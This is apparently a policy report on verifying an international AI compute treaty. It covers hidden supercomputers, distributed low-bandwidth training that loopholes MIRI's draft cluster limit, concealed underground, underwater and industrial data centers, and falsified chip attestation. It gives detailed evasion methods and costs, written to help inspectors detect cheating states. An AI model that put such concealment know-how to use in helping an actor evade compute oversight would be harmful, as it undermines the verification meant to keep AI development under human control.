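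The better compromise is probably to register every supercomputer above a few hundred H100e, whatever chips it uses, but not individual gaming cards. Sellers could report bulk orders of cards, and the cluster limit would still make it illegal to link them. For secret computers used for weapons work, inspectors might have to settle for measuring power and network traffic from outside, which would leave thousands of H100e unverified on each side. That is tiny compared with the 15.8 million H100e that Epoch counts in the largest known AI data centers, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), but it is still much more than MIRI's limits would allow.

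### Yield, time and signatures

The yields for supercomputers are peak speeds, and a real training run would reach perhaps a fifth to a third of those speeds. The purchase times are guesses.

| Hardware | Possible yield | Time needed | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming cards | 13,000 to 63,000 H100e from 236,000 cards, or less | Months to a year to buy and install | Bulk orders, 136 megawatts of power, cards missing from shops |
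| Server CPUs | 24,000 H100e from 100,000 chips as fast as the LX2, much less from ordinary ones | Weeks, if the state already owns them | High power use for the work declared, customers who lose their servers |
| FPGAs | 2,000 to 5,000 H100e from 100,000 cards | Months, plus time to write the software | Orders far above normal demand |
| Accelerators below a threshold | 15,000 H100e from 100,000 H20s | Days, if they are already installed | Sales records, if the agreement requires them |
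| National supercomputers | 5,700 H100e (Sunway) to 21,000 (the GPU system) each | Days to reassign | Scientists whose jobs stop running, changes in power use |

National supercomputers are the quickest source of computing power because they are already running and a government can order their use directly. Gaming cards could provide more, but they need new buildings and a lot of electricity. CPU machines also need a lot of power for the AI speed they deliver. LineShine, for example, draws 42.2 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), while 11,000 H100s would draw under 8 megawatts before cooling.

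China has kept large supercomputers out of the rankings before. Morgan reports that two Chinese machines passed 1 exaflop before any American one did, and that China never announced them publicly but let enough information reach American experts for the news to get out. LineShine was "previously unannounced" when it topped the list in June 2026, according to Maruccia. But in August 2025 the flame simulation paper had already described tests on a 256-node pilot with the same LX2 processors. Scientists publish the work they do on new machines, so a verifier who reads their papers could learn of a machine long before its owner submits a score. A machine reserved for secret training would produce no such papers, but its designers and suppliers might still describe the prototypes.

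## Spreading training across many small sites

A state with hidden chips could put them all in one building, where they would work best but be easiest to find, or spread them over dozens or thousands of small sites that communicate over the internet. Until a few years ago, chips spread out this way would have been useless for training a large model. Newer training methods have changed that, and in 2026 a researcher at MIRI showed that these methods create a loophole in the institute's own draft treaty.

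### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In ordinary training, many groups of chips hold the same model and each processes a different share of the data. Each group computes its own gradients, and all of them must average these before taking the next step. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips that update each other several times a second. The time this takes depends on the size of the model and the speed of the connection:

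time per update = 2 × weights × bits per weight ÷ bandwidth

The factor of 2 is there because each site both sends and receives. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates the synchronization time for DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion weights. With 32-bit numbers and a home connection that uploads at 60 megabits per second, synchronizing one update takes about eight days. Training the model took about 235,000 updates, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years. The largest model that sites could synchronize in ten minutes over such a connection has 600 million weights.

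### Training alone, then merging

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which lets sites work alone for long stretches. One round goes like this:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains on its own data for H steps and ends up with slightly different weights, θₘ.
3. Each site computes the difference, Δₘ = θ − θₘ, and sends it to the others.
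4. The sites average the differences and all move to the same new weights, θ − α × average(Δₘ), where α sets the size of the move.

DiLoCo also adds part of the previous update to each new one, which improves the model. Because the sites communicate once every H steps, traffic falls by a factor of H. Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo's developers raised H to as much as 500 with only a small loss of quality.

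Sites can also compress what they send. For Covenant-72B, a model trained over the internet in 2026, each site sent only the 64 largest values in every block of 4,096. Each value took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position, so a block needed 896 bits instead of 131,072, or 146 times fewer. Each site kept a running total of what it had left out and added that to its next update. The sites also trained for 30 steps between exchanges, so overall they sent about 4,400 times less data than in ordinary training.

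A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces while the chips keep computing. Google went further with Decoupled DiLoCo, in which no site waits for the others. A central server merges whatever updates have arrived and gives less weight to sites that have fallen behind. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) matched ordinary training on models with up to 9 billion weights, split among eight groups of chips. They also mixed two types of Google chip in one run and simulated frequent hardware failures without hurting the model. Both abilities would help a cheating state, which could combine old, smuggled and domestic chips and keep training if inspectors shut down a site.

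According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Google also used the method to train a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, with 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary distributed training.

The main drawback is that the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them wastes some of the work. Epoch AI finds that training on eight sites instead of one takes 1.5 times as much compute for the same result. If every further eightfold increase in sites multiplies the compute by another 1.5, a run on 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a central one. Nobody has tested DiLoCo on anywhere near 10,000 sites.

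### The largest runs so far

| Run | Weights | Hardware | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 sites with 8 H100s each | 6 × 10²² FLOP |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 sites with 8 B200s each | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Orion-100B (stopped early) | 100 billion | 48 single A100s in 5 data centers | about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| GPT-4, trained centrally (estimate) | | | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

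Covenant-72B is the largest well-documented training run over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data center on nearly twice as much text and released in 2023. Covenant scored 67.1% on a broad knowledge test, against 65.6% for Llama 2. On a test of common sense, Covenant scored 80.6% and Llama 2 scored 84.3%. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, and training continued as they joined and left.

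The published time for exchanging updates seems too short. Lidin and colleagues report that the sites trained for 20 minutes, then exchanged updates in 70 seconds, with downloads limited to 500 megabits per second. But each compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, and downloading 19 of them at that speed would take about ten minutes. Some sites may have had faster connections, or some of the transfer may have overlapped with training. Even if each exchange took the full ten minutes, the chips would have been computing two-thirds of the time.

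In these data-parallel runs, every site holds the whole model, so each site's memory limits the model's size. Orion-100B avoided this by splitting the model into 16 parts, each on a single A100 that passed its results to the next. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the system ran at about 65% of the speed of chips in one data center. The figure is the company's own, from a run it stopped after two days to save money. The 48 chips together equal only 15 H100e, so the result is weak evidence of how such a network would perform with thousands of chips.

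Others have made larger claims. 0G Labs (2026) says it trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025, but its press release omits how much text it used. The company began retraining the model in public in March 2026. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that after Covenant AI left the network on which it had trained its model, the remaining participants planned to train one with a trillion weights. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) reports that in June, Pluralis trained a model with only 8 billion weights on thousands of mixed GPUs, including gaming cards.

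Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than the first stage of training, because most of the computation goes into generating rollouts, the attempts at a task that the model then learns from. A site can generate rollouts without exchanging gradients. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to generate rollouts for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, and generating them took four times as much compute as learning from them.

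Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that frontier models such as Grok 4 had used about 1,000 times more compute than the largest training runs done over the internet. Compute had been growing about 20-fold a year for internet runs and 5-fold for frontier runs. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in roughly five and a half years. Epoch doubts that this will happen, mainly because small developers can't gather enough chips. It notes that Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak.

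A verifier should take little reassurance from that argument, because a government doesn't need volunteers and can train a forbidden model without catching up with the frontier. Covenant-72B already used almost half of the 10²⁴ FLOP maximum that MIRI's draft treaty would allow anyone.

### The hole in MIRI's definition

The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100e also applies to chips in different places if the links between their machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". MIRI's April 2026 blog post *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* explains that the drafters picked that speed because it is slower than the links between AI machines but faster than almost any home connection.

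The clause about working together already forbids a network of small sites, even if the links between them are slow. But an inspector who found one room with 16 chips would see nothing illegal, and the owner could deny that the room was part of a network.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, May 2026), the full study behind the post, uses a simulator built from published experiments to estimate how far such a network could get. Rahman kept every site below 16 H100e, with an ordinary connection of 100 megabits per second, and capped each run at 740 days. At today's pace of progress, a run longer than about four and a half months would be overtaken by one that started later with better chips and algorithms, but Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow progress enough to make two-year runs worthwhile.

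The number of sites follows from a short calculation:

sites = target FLOP ÷ (speed of a site × utilization × time × efficiency)

For a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the cheapest choice is a site with 16 of Nvidia's GH200s, which are about as fast as H100s and have more memory. Each site performs 3.2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. At 40% utilization, which Rahman's results imply, it performs 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP in 740 days, so 13 sites would be enough if spreading the training lost no efficiency. The simulated efficiency is 37%, which raises the number to 34.

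| Target | Sites | H100e | Hardware cost | Central run that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (limit in the draft treaty) | 2 | 32 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (threshold in the EU AI Act) | 34 | 540 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 9,900 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (threshold in California's SB 53) | 4,706 | 75,000 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

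The last column falls behind the first because small sites can hold only small models. By a common rule of thumb, a model uses compute best when it trains on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per weight. At six operations per weight per token, the ideal compute for N weights is about 120 × N². Sixteen H100s can hold a model with 91 billion weights, for which the ideal is about 10²⁴ FLOP. Compute beyond that still improves the model, but less and less.

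Rahman's own figures don't support his conclusion that distributed training can produce models as capable as current frontier ones. A network costing $3.8 billion would yield a model about as good as a central run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly what GPT-4 took. He argues that the adjustment for training past the ideal amount of text is too large for models that go only somewhat past it, since developers do this on purpose to get models that are cheaper to run. But at 10²⁶ FLOP the model would have trained on 51 times the ideal amount.

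The estimates for larger networks are also the most speculative. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. He also assumes the evader has tens of trillions of tokens of good text, which may be more than anyone has collected from the open web. But Covenant-72B did better than several of his assumptions, and he estimates a larger efficiency loss at 34 sites than Epoch's rule gives (a factor of 2.7 against about 2). The figures up to 10²⁵ FLOP therefore seem fairly reliable.

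### What the repair does

MIRI responded by limiting memory as well as speed. Fifty older A100s total just under 16 H100e but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with 250 billion weights. Under the new definition, states must also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s. The April post says the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces the evader to use five times as many sites. The full report also gives a factor of five for a model of equal quality, which would raise 34 sites to about 170, but it puts the extra cost at roughly 50% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

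But the repair doesn't prevent the cheapest way of breaking the treaty. That network reaches 10²⁴ FLOP with two sites of 16 H100s each, exactly at both limits. And the gain at 10²⁵ FLOP depends on slow connections. In Rahman's bandwidth table, 16 sites with 16 H100s each reach 10²⁵ FLOP over 1 gigabit per second links for $13 million, and their model is nearly as good as the one from 34 sites with more memory. A government could easily install links that fast.

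Slowing the internet would work better in theory. At 10 megabits per second, the same target would take 3,082 sites and $2.8 billion. But verifiers would have to keep every home and business connection far below current speeds, and Rahman rejects the idea as politically impossible. Low-communication training also weakens the bandwidth limits that inspectors might place inside declared data centers.

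### Who would notice

MIRI's April post argues that the network would be exposed, because it would need tens of thousands of sites with technicians visiting each one, and somebody would talk. This is convincing for a private company, but whether it holds for a state depends on the size of the network. The full report's largest example has 4,706 sites, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need between 16 and 170.

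The hardware failure rate gives a rough estimate of how many technicians a network would need. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, it had about one hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, 16 sites with 256 chips in total would have a failure every eight days, 170 sites with 2,700 chips in total would have about one a day, and 4,706 sites would have about 36 a day. If one technician can look after ten sites, the three networks would need 2, 17 and about 470 technicians. These staffing numbers are guesses, and the real ones could be lower because the run can continue without a broken site.

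If each insider has a 0.5% chance per year of reporting the project, the chance that at least one does so within two years is 39% with 50 insiders and nearly 100% with 1,000. This calculation assumes that insiders act independently, though, and a government could choose them from its security services and put the sites on military bases. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private evaders but rates them low against states.

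Internet traffic is an even weaker clue. Each site in the 10²⁵ FLOP example needs less than 40 megabits per second, which an average American home connection can carry. At that rate, a site would move up to 13 terabytes a month, far more than most households use, but an office that backs up video might use as much. The operators could vary the timing or route the data through other servers, and the state would control the phone companies that hold the records. Rahman rates traffic monitoring as very ineffective against anyone. The sites would also be nearly invisible from above, since 16 H100s draw about 11 kilowatts before cooling, as much as six electric heaters.

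Inspectors who got into one site might find a full copy of the forbidden model, since every site in a data-parallel run holds one unless the operators wipe it first. They could also discover the other sites, because the software has to know where to send its updates. Rahman recommends inspecting all suspected sites at once, because the run would survive the loss of a few. The cheating state also has to protect its secret model from theft at every site.

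Chip purchases are a good clue when a company has to buy its hardware, but a government could use chips it had diverted. If China left 1% of its legal and domestic chip stock out of its declaration, those 12,000 H100-equivalents would fill 750 sites. Tracking chips remains the best defense because a dispersed network needs more chips than a central one to train the same model. Rahman still expects a registry with location checks to be only moderately effective against states, partly because of older chips.

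### Fewer, larger sites

All these networks keep each site within the treaty's size limit so that it looks legal. A state that is confident it can keep its sites secret has no reason to follow that limit. It could instead use sites of about 1,000 H100e, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether intelligence services could find sites of that size.

With ten such sites, Epoch's rule gives an efficiency loss of a factor of about 1.6. At 50% utilization on 8-bit numbers, the network would do 6.3 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second, pass 10²⁴ FLOP in two days and reach 10²⁶ in six months. It would need 10,000 chips, compared with 75,000 in Rahman's network of tiny sites, and far fewer people. Each site could also hold a far larger model. The disadvantage is that an inspector who entered any of the sites would find it in violation of the agreement.

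AI companies have their own reasons to improve this kind of training. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites to get around the limits of local power grids. Any method that companies publish for linking giant data centers could help a state link small ones. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats linked data centers separately from volunteer networks on the internet, and the linked data centers are probably more important for catching a state that cheats.

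### Yield, time and signatures

Spreading chips across many sites doesn't give a state more chips, so the yields in this section are counted in training runs. The times don't include the months needed to set up the sites.

| Network | Possible yield | Time needed | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sites of 16 H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | Two years | 32 missing chips, an insider |
| 16 to 170 sites of up to 16 H100e | 10²⁵ FLOP | Two years | 250 to 2,700 missing chips, steady uploads, repair visits |
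| 4,706 sites of 16 H100s | 10²⁶ FLOP, if the extrapolation holds | Two years | 75,000 missing chips, hundreds of staff, dozens of repairs a day |
| 10 sites of 1,000 H100e | 10²⁶ FLOP | Six months | 10,000 missing chips, 0.7 megawatts plus cooling at each site |

A state could train faster by using more sites. At 60% efficiency, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take about two sites of 16 H100s running for two years, or about nine running for six months. The shorter run would give inspectors and insiders a quarter of the time to expose the project.

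## Hiding a large data center from satellites and power records

Spreading chips over many small sites wastes compute and limits the size of the model. A state that hid 100,000 H100e in one place could train at full efficiency and, at the speed in the MIRI example, pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days. But a site of that size uses as much electricity as a city and has to release the same amount of energy as heat.

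### Power and heat

An estimate of a site's power starts from its chips:

facility power = chips × watts per chip × server overhead × IT overhead × cooling overhead

Server overhead covers the processors, memory and fans around the accelerators. IT overhead covers other computing equipment, such as network switches, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets it at 1.14. For cooling overhead, which also includes losses in the power supply, Epoch assumes a peak value of 1.2 for companies like Google and 1.4 for most others. A hidden site would probably cool less efficiently than Google does, so 1.4 is the better assumption.

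An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, so the server overhead is 1.82. For 100,000 H100s:

100,000 × 700 W × 1.82 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 203 MW

About 186,000 American homes use that much power. Excluding cooling, the figure is 145 MW. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives a similar figure of 150 MW for the same cluster.

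Newer chips do more work per watt. A Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB200 systems draws 1,200 watts but does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so 40,000 of them replace 100,000 H100s. Chinese chips are less efficient. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia runs 81,000 H100 equivalents on 170 MW of IT power, which is the power used by the computers alone. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that a Google site in Nebraska will run 904,000 H100 equivalents on 395 MW in 2028.

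| Chips | IT power per H100e | Facility power, 100,000 H100e | Facility power, 500,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend, as at Horinger | 2,100 W | 294 MW | 1,470 MW |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,450 W | 203 MW | 1,020 MW |
| Nvidia Blackwell (GB200) | 840 W | 117 MW | 585 MW |
| Google's chips, as projected for Omaha in 2028 | 440 W | 61 MW | 306 MW |

In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operational AI data center, at about 946 MW. A hidden site with 500,000 H100s would draw slightly more power, and one with Ascends about 50% more. A site with 100,000 H100s would be unremarkable among the 99 known data centers Epoch AI listed in July 2026, which had a combined IT power of 15.7 GW, an average of 159 MW each.

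Almost all of this electricity turns into heat. Epoch counted seven cooling towers beside one of Google's buildings in Omaha, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated that they could remove about 210 MW of heat. The building's permit listed almost exactly the same capacity. The cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about seven such towers, or some other way to remove the heat.

### Construction, deliveries and staff

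The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Builders clear the land, put up halls and bring in transformers, chillers and generators from specialized suppliers. At Epoch's rate of $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the buildings and utility works for 100,000 H100s would cost about $1.7 billion. A state that reused an existing building would save time and avoid the most visible part of the work.

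Fiber is probably the easiest trace to hide. A cluster in one place exchanges its gradients inside the building, and the state could bring in the training text on hard drives.

A large data center is hard to run without staff. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would be interrupted about every half hour, so technicians would have to be on site day and night. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. The lists probably omit many of the people who built and maintained the data centers. A secret project could manage with fewer people, especially if AI takes over more of the engineering, but it would still need electricians and builders.

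### What satellites show

Epoch AI distinguishes an AI data center from a warehouse or factory by the combination of cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a substation. In China the substation is often inside a rectangular building, but its cables are still visible. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite show when builders clear land and add roofs. Epoch buys images with a resolution of 30 centimeters or better to count the fans on the cooling units.

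Analysts can estimate a site's power from the number and size of its cooling fans. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that this estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, but where Epoch had another figure for comparison, its estimates fell between 77% and 118% of that figure. Misidentifying a cooling unit can cause a much larger error. Epoch once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts.

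Satellite images can also show whether a site is running. Epoch AI judged one building at Horinger, a large Chinese site, to be operational in August 2026 partly because colored smears in the image showed that some of its fans were turning. Outsiders follow the site in some detail without Huawei's permission, although Epoch also uses company disclosures.

Wasil and colleagues consider thermal images particularly promising for finding concealed data centers because computing heat is hard to mask. Epoch uses thermal images from drones, but a verifier would need permission to fly one over another country. The Landsat 8 satellite has a thermal resolution of 100 meters, too coarse to pick out a cooling tower. SatVu's commercial HotSat-2 satellite resolves 3.5 meters by day and night, so a 5.5-meter cooling fan would fill one or two pixels. But heat alone doesn't identify a data center, since steelworks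 and bakeries also give off heat.

As of December 3, 2026, Epoch estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is in places Epoch hasn't studied, and Epoch warns that many sites under 100 MW could add up to a lot of compute. Some buildings are also hard to assess from above. The standard Amazon data center has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter.

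None of this tests whether satellites could find a site that a government was hiding. Epoch AI usually starts with a news report, a company announcement or a permit and then looks for the building. It says in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that massive chillers are hard to hide, but the companies it tracks have little reason to hide them. A government could keep the permits secret and the project out of the press. Intelligence agencies would then have to search whole regions, though with better satellites than Epoch can hire.

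### What power records show

Most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night, but a data center's demand is high and nearly flat. An analyst with a utility's records could therefore list every customer with that pattern and check what each one does. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, cold stores and some factories have the same pattern. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of over 10 GW, and single mines reach 500 MW. With 500 MW, a data center could run Blackwell chips equivalent to more than 400,000 H100s.

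The larger problem is that a cheating state controls its utilities and could edit their power records before inspectors saw them. Wasil and colleagues suggest obtaining grid data through espionage or measuring activity on the grid directly. An agreement could also let inspectors put their own meters on large substations, and those readings would be much harder to falsify than the state's records.

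### Underground and underwater

A state could put a cluster in an old mine, or dig a new cavern and disguise the work as mining or civil engineering. *How to Catch a GPU* cites about 2,000 square meters of floor space for a facility with 10,000 H100 equivalents, so one with 100,000 would need about 20,000 square meters. Digging a cavern that size with five-meter ceilings would mean removing at least 100,000 cubic meters of rock, or more than 10,000 truckloads. Using an old mine would avoid most of that excavation.

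An underground data center would still have to get rid of its heat. Removing 203 MW with air that warms by 15°C would take about 11,000 cubic meters of air per second. At 10 meters per second, the vents would need a total area of about four tennis courts, and warm air would rise from them all year. Water works better, because about 5 cubic meters per second, warmed by 10°C, would be enough, and a river could supply that. The state would then have to hide the pipes, and the river would be warmer downstream.

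A large body of moving water hides heat much better. Teague and colleagues studied whether a state could run 100,000 H100e on the seabed. The rise in water temperature is roughly

temperature rise = heat ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of the cluster × depth of mixing)

If a data center releases 200 MW of heat into the sea across 100 meters, and the heat mixes through 10 meters of water, a current of 0.17 meters per second keeps the temperature rise to 0.3°C, which is within the sea's natural variation. Coastal currents are usually faster. Satellites have followed the warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant of about 5,900 MW for up to 100 kilometers, but that plant releases its heat at one point on the surface.

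Sound is a better clue to a seabed cluster than heat. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and a sensor might detect the cluster from 5 to 20 kilometers away. The sensor would have to be inside the suspect's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also make similar sounds. Inspectors could confirm a suspicion by mapping the seabed with a sonar drone, but an agreement would have to allow it.

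Building and repairing an underwater cluster would be much harder to hide. It would need 75 to 100 steel pods at 2 MW each, and nobody is known to have operated pods that large underwater. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which need similar pressure hulls, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables. Satellites can monitor the shipyards and track the ships. Microsoft's 864-server test module off Orkney lost fewer than 1% of its servers in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land, but it drew only 240 kilowatts and contained no GPUs. Technicians couldn't have repaired it without raising it. Large training runs also require technicians to reseat loose network connections by hand, so a seabed cluster would need many spare links and chips. Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater sites are a much harder route than underground or disguised ones, and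 the rate at which links and chips fail makes that convincing.

### Factories, power plants and military areas

According to Teague and colleagues, a data center disguised as an industrial building is the easiest to hide. The servers arrive with other freight, and workers coming and going don't look suspicious. Heavy industry can also be a plausible reason for using a lot of electricity. An aluminum smelter making 500,000 metric tons a year at about 14 megawatt-hours per ton draws 800 MW day and night. A cluster of Blackwell chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s would add 15% to that.

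Inspectors could expose a data center disguised as an industrial plant by comparing the plant's output with its electricity use. A smelter that used 15% more power per ton than similar ones would warrant investigation. The check works especially well for cryptocurrency mines, because anyone can verify a mine's output. A supposed mine that earned too few coins for its electricity would be suspicious, though its owner could claim to use old machines.

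A state could put a data center inside a power plant, where its electricity would never pass through the public grid and the plant's cooling towers would already release far more heat than the chips. But a 1,000 MW plant that supplied 200 MW to hidden chips would sell 20% less electricity than its fuel use implied. Outsiders can estimate fuel use from coal deliveries or gas flows, but they would also need to know how much electricity the plant sells.

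A state could instead build a new generator for the site. Gas and nuclear generators typically turn only a third to a half of their heat into electricity, so they would double or triple the heat the site has to lose. Gas turbines can also be seen in satellite images, which Epoch used to identify those at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts. They think a state could covertly set up hundreds of megawatts for a training run spread over several sites, though not easily.

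On a military base, a state doesn't need to explain guards, closed airspace or underground construction. Outsiders can therefore conclude little from construction alone, as with Beijing Military City, a complex of about 1,500 acres in the southwest of the capital. In a personal opinion piece, *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, draws on Financial Times reporting to argue that the complex could be cover for a secret AI data center. The site has signs of underground construction, room to expand and a nearby lake that could provide cooling and partly mask the heat.

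There is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the complex, as Webster says after what he calls a preliminary, non-specialist review. He thinks it is probably a hardened command center, whatever else it may be. That would explain the digging and the security equally well, so neither is much evidence of a data center. Power lines for hundreds of megawatts, a cooling plant or deliveries of accelerators would be better evidence.

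Waste heat released into a lake could still be detectable. Teague and colleagues calculate that releasing 150 MW into calm water would warm it by about 0.7°C, or by 2.4°C in summer, when the warm upper layer doesn't mix with the water below. Both figures exceed the sea's natural variation, which they put at 0.3 to 0.5°C. Military sites would also be among the hardest places for inspectors to enter. Exempting them from an agreement would leave the best hiding places open, but an agreement that included them might never get signed.

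### Searching for buildings or tracking chips

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections of suspicious sites as supplements to their six layers of verification, because a state can evade them even if the verifier uses them well. They expect both methods to work poorly on sites that are underwater or otherwise hidden and well guarded. But hiding a site costs money and requires more accomplices, which gives whistleblower programs and intelligence agencies more people to reach. For example, a state that hired one of the few companies with experience of underwater data centers would have to trust that company's staff to keep the secret.

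Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 MW, too little to stand out. Searching for data centers also turns up the wrong ones, since more than 80% of data-center power goes to work other than AI, some of it on classified government networks. Scher and Thiergart would mainly track chips from the factory onwards, but they also favor monitoring data-center construction, and they think 100,000 H100s in one place would probably be detected.

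Chip tracking is still weakest at the initial count of existing chips. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The paper's guess is that about a million chips would remain unexplained even after more work. A verifier would therefore most need to search for hidden data centers at the start of an agreement. The chip count would help by limiting how large a hidden data center could be, because a state with 12,000 chips unaccounted for can't be hiding a cluster of 100,000.

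### How large a cluster is hard to hide

*How to Catch a GPU* estimates how detection changes with data center size. The power figures below come from applying the formula to H100s, so they are about twice the paper's own, which leave out most of the overhead.

| Cluster | Power | What is visible outside | If nobody hides it | If a state hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100e | 0.2 MW | A shipping container with air conditioners | Almost impossible to identify | Almost impossible to identify |
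| 1,000 H100e | 2 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Hard to identify | Harder still |
| 10,000 H100e | 20 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | Mostly detectable | Could escape |
| 100,000 H100e | 203 MW | Rows of cooling units and a large substation | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but possible |

The change around 10,000 H100e comes mainly from cooling. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings over 18,500 square meters have cooling towers, but only 3% of smaller buildings do, so several towers beside a small building look odd. Joshua Clymer's program for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below 10 MW.

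This is thin evidence for a treaty limit. The paper says that its figure of 10,000 H100e rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The four sites Clymer missed drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW, so they don't show where between 3.2 and 10 MW detection starts to fail. The sample also provides no evidence about sites with buried cooling plants. A state would probably find it hard to hide 100,000 H100e. This is less certain for 10,000, and it would be unsafe to count on finding anything smaller.

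The amount of compute a state could hide also depends on its chips. If satellites can find sites above 10 MW of total power, a site just under that threshold could hold the equivalent of about 3,400 H100s using Huawei's Ascends, 4,900 using H100s, or 8,500 using Blackwells. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10 MW building could hold about ten times as much compute in five years and look the same from above.

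## Faking what chips report about themselves

A state could leave its chips in a declared building and falsify the reports they send to the verifier, which would spare it from having to hide a data center for as long as it runs. Verifiers like such reports because software could check a million chips a day without an inspector on site. But the reports rely on a secret stored in each chip, and the state under inspection owns the chips.

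### How attestation works

Attestation uses a pair of numbers: a private key that stays inside the chip and a public key that anyone may know. Anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the private key, but can't produce one. A typical check goes like this:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip its own private key and records the matching public key.
2. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, so that the owner can't replay an old answer.
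3. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of its firmware (its built-in control software) and settings, and signs the fingerprint together with the random number.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the fingerprint with those of approved software.

Nvidia's data-center GPUs already produce signed reports about themselves. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that these reports don't reveal where the machine is, and that anyone relying on them has to trust Nvidia's system of keys.

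Every part of a chip's report about itself can be false. A state that has copied a chip's private key can sign reports for that chip even if it is somewhere else or no longer exists. It can send the fingerprint of approved firmware while the chip runs something different. It can make a chip appear to be somewhere it isn't. And if it controls the software that writes the chip's activity log, it can list a permitted job instead of a forbidden training run.

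A state can also stop a chip from reporting and say that the chip is broken. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs whose operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a stock of 1.2 million chips would lose 5,400 a year. If each one stopped reporting for a week before its replacement, about 100 broken chips would not be reporting at any time. Maintenance and power cuts would add to that, but several thousand chips not reporting should prompt a visit.

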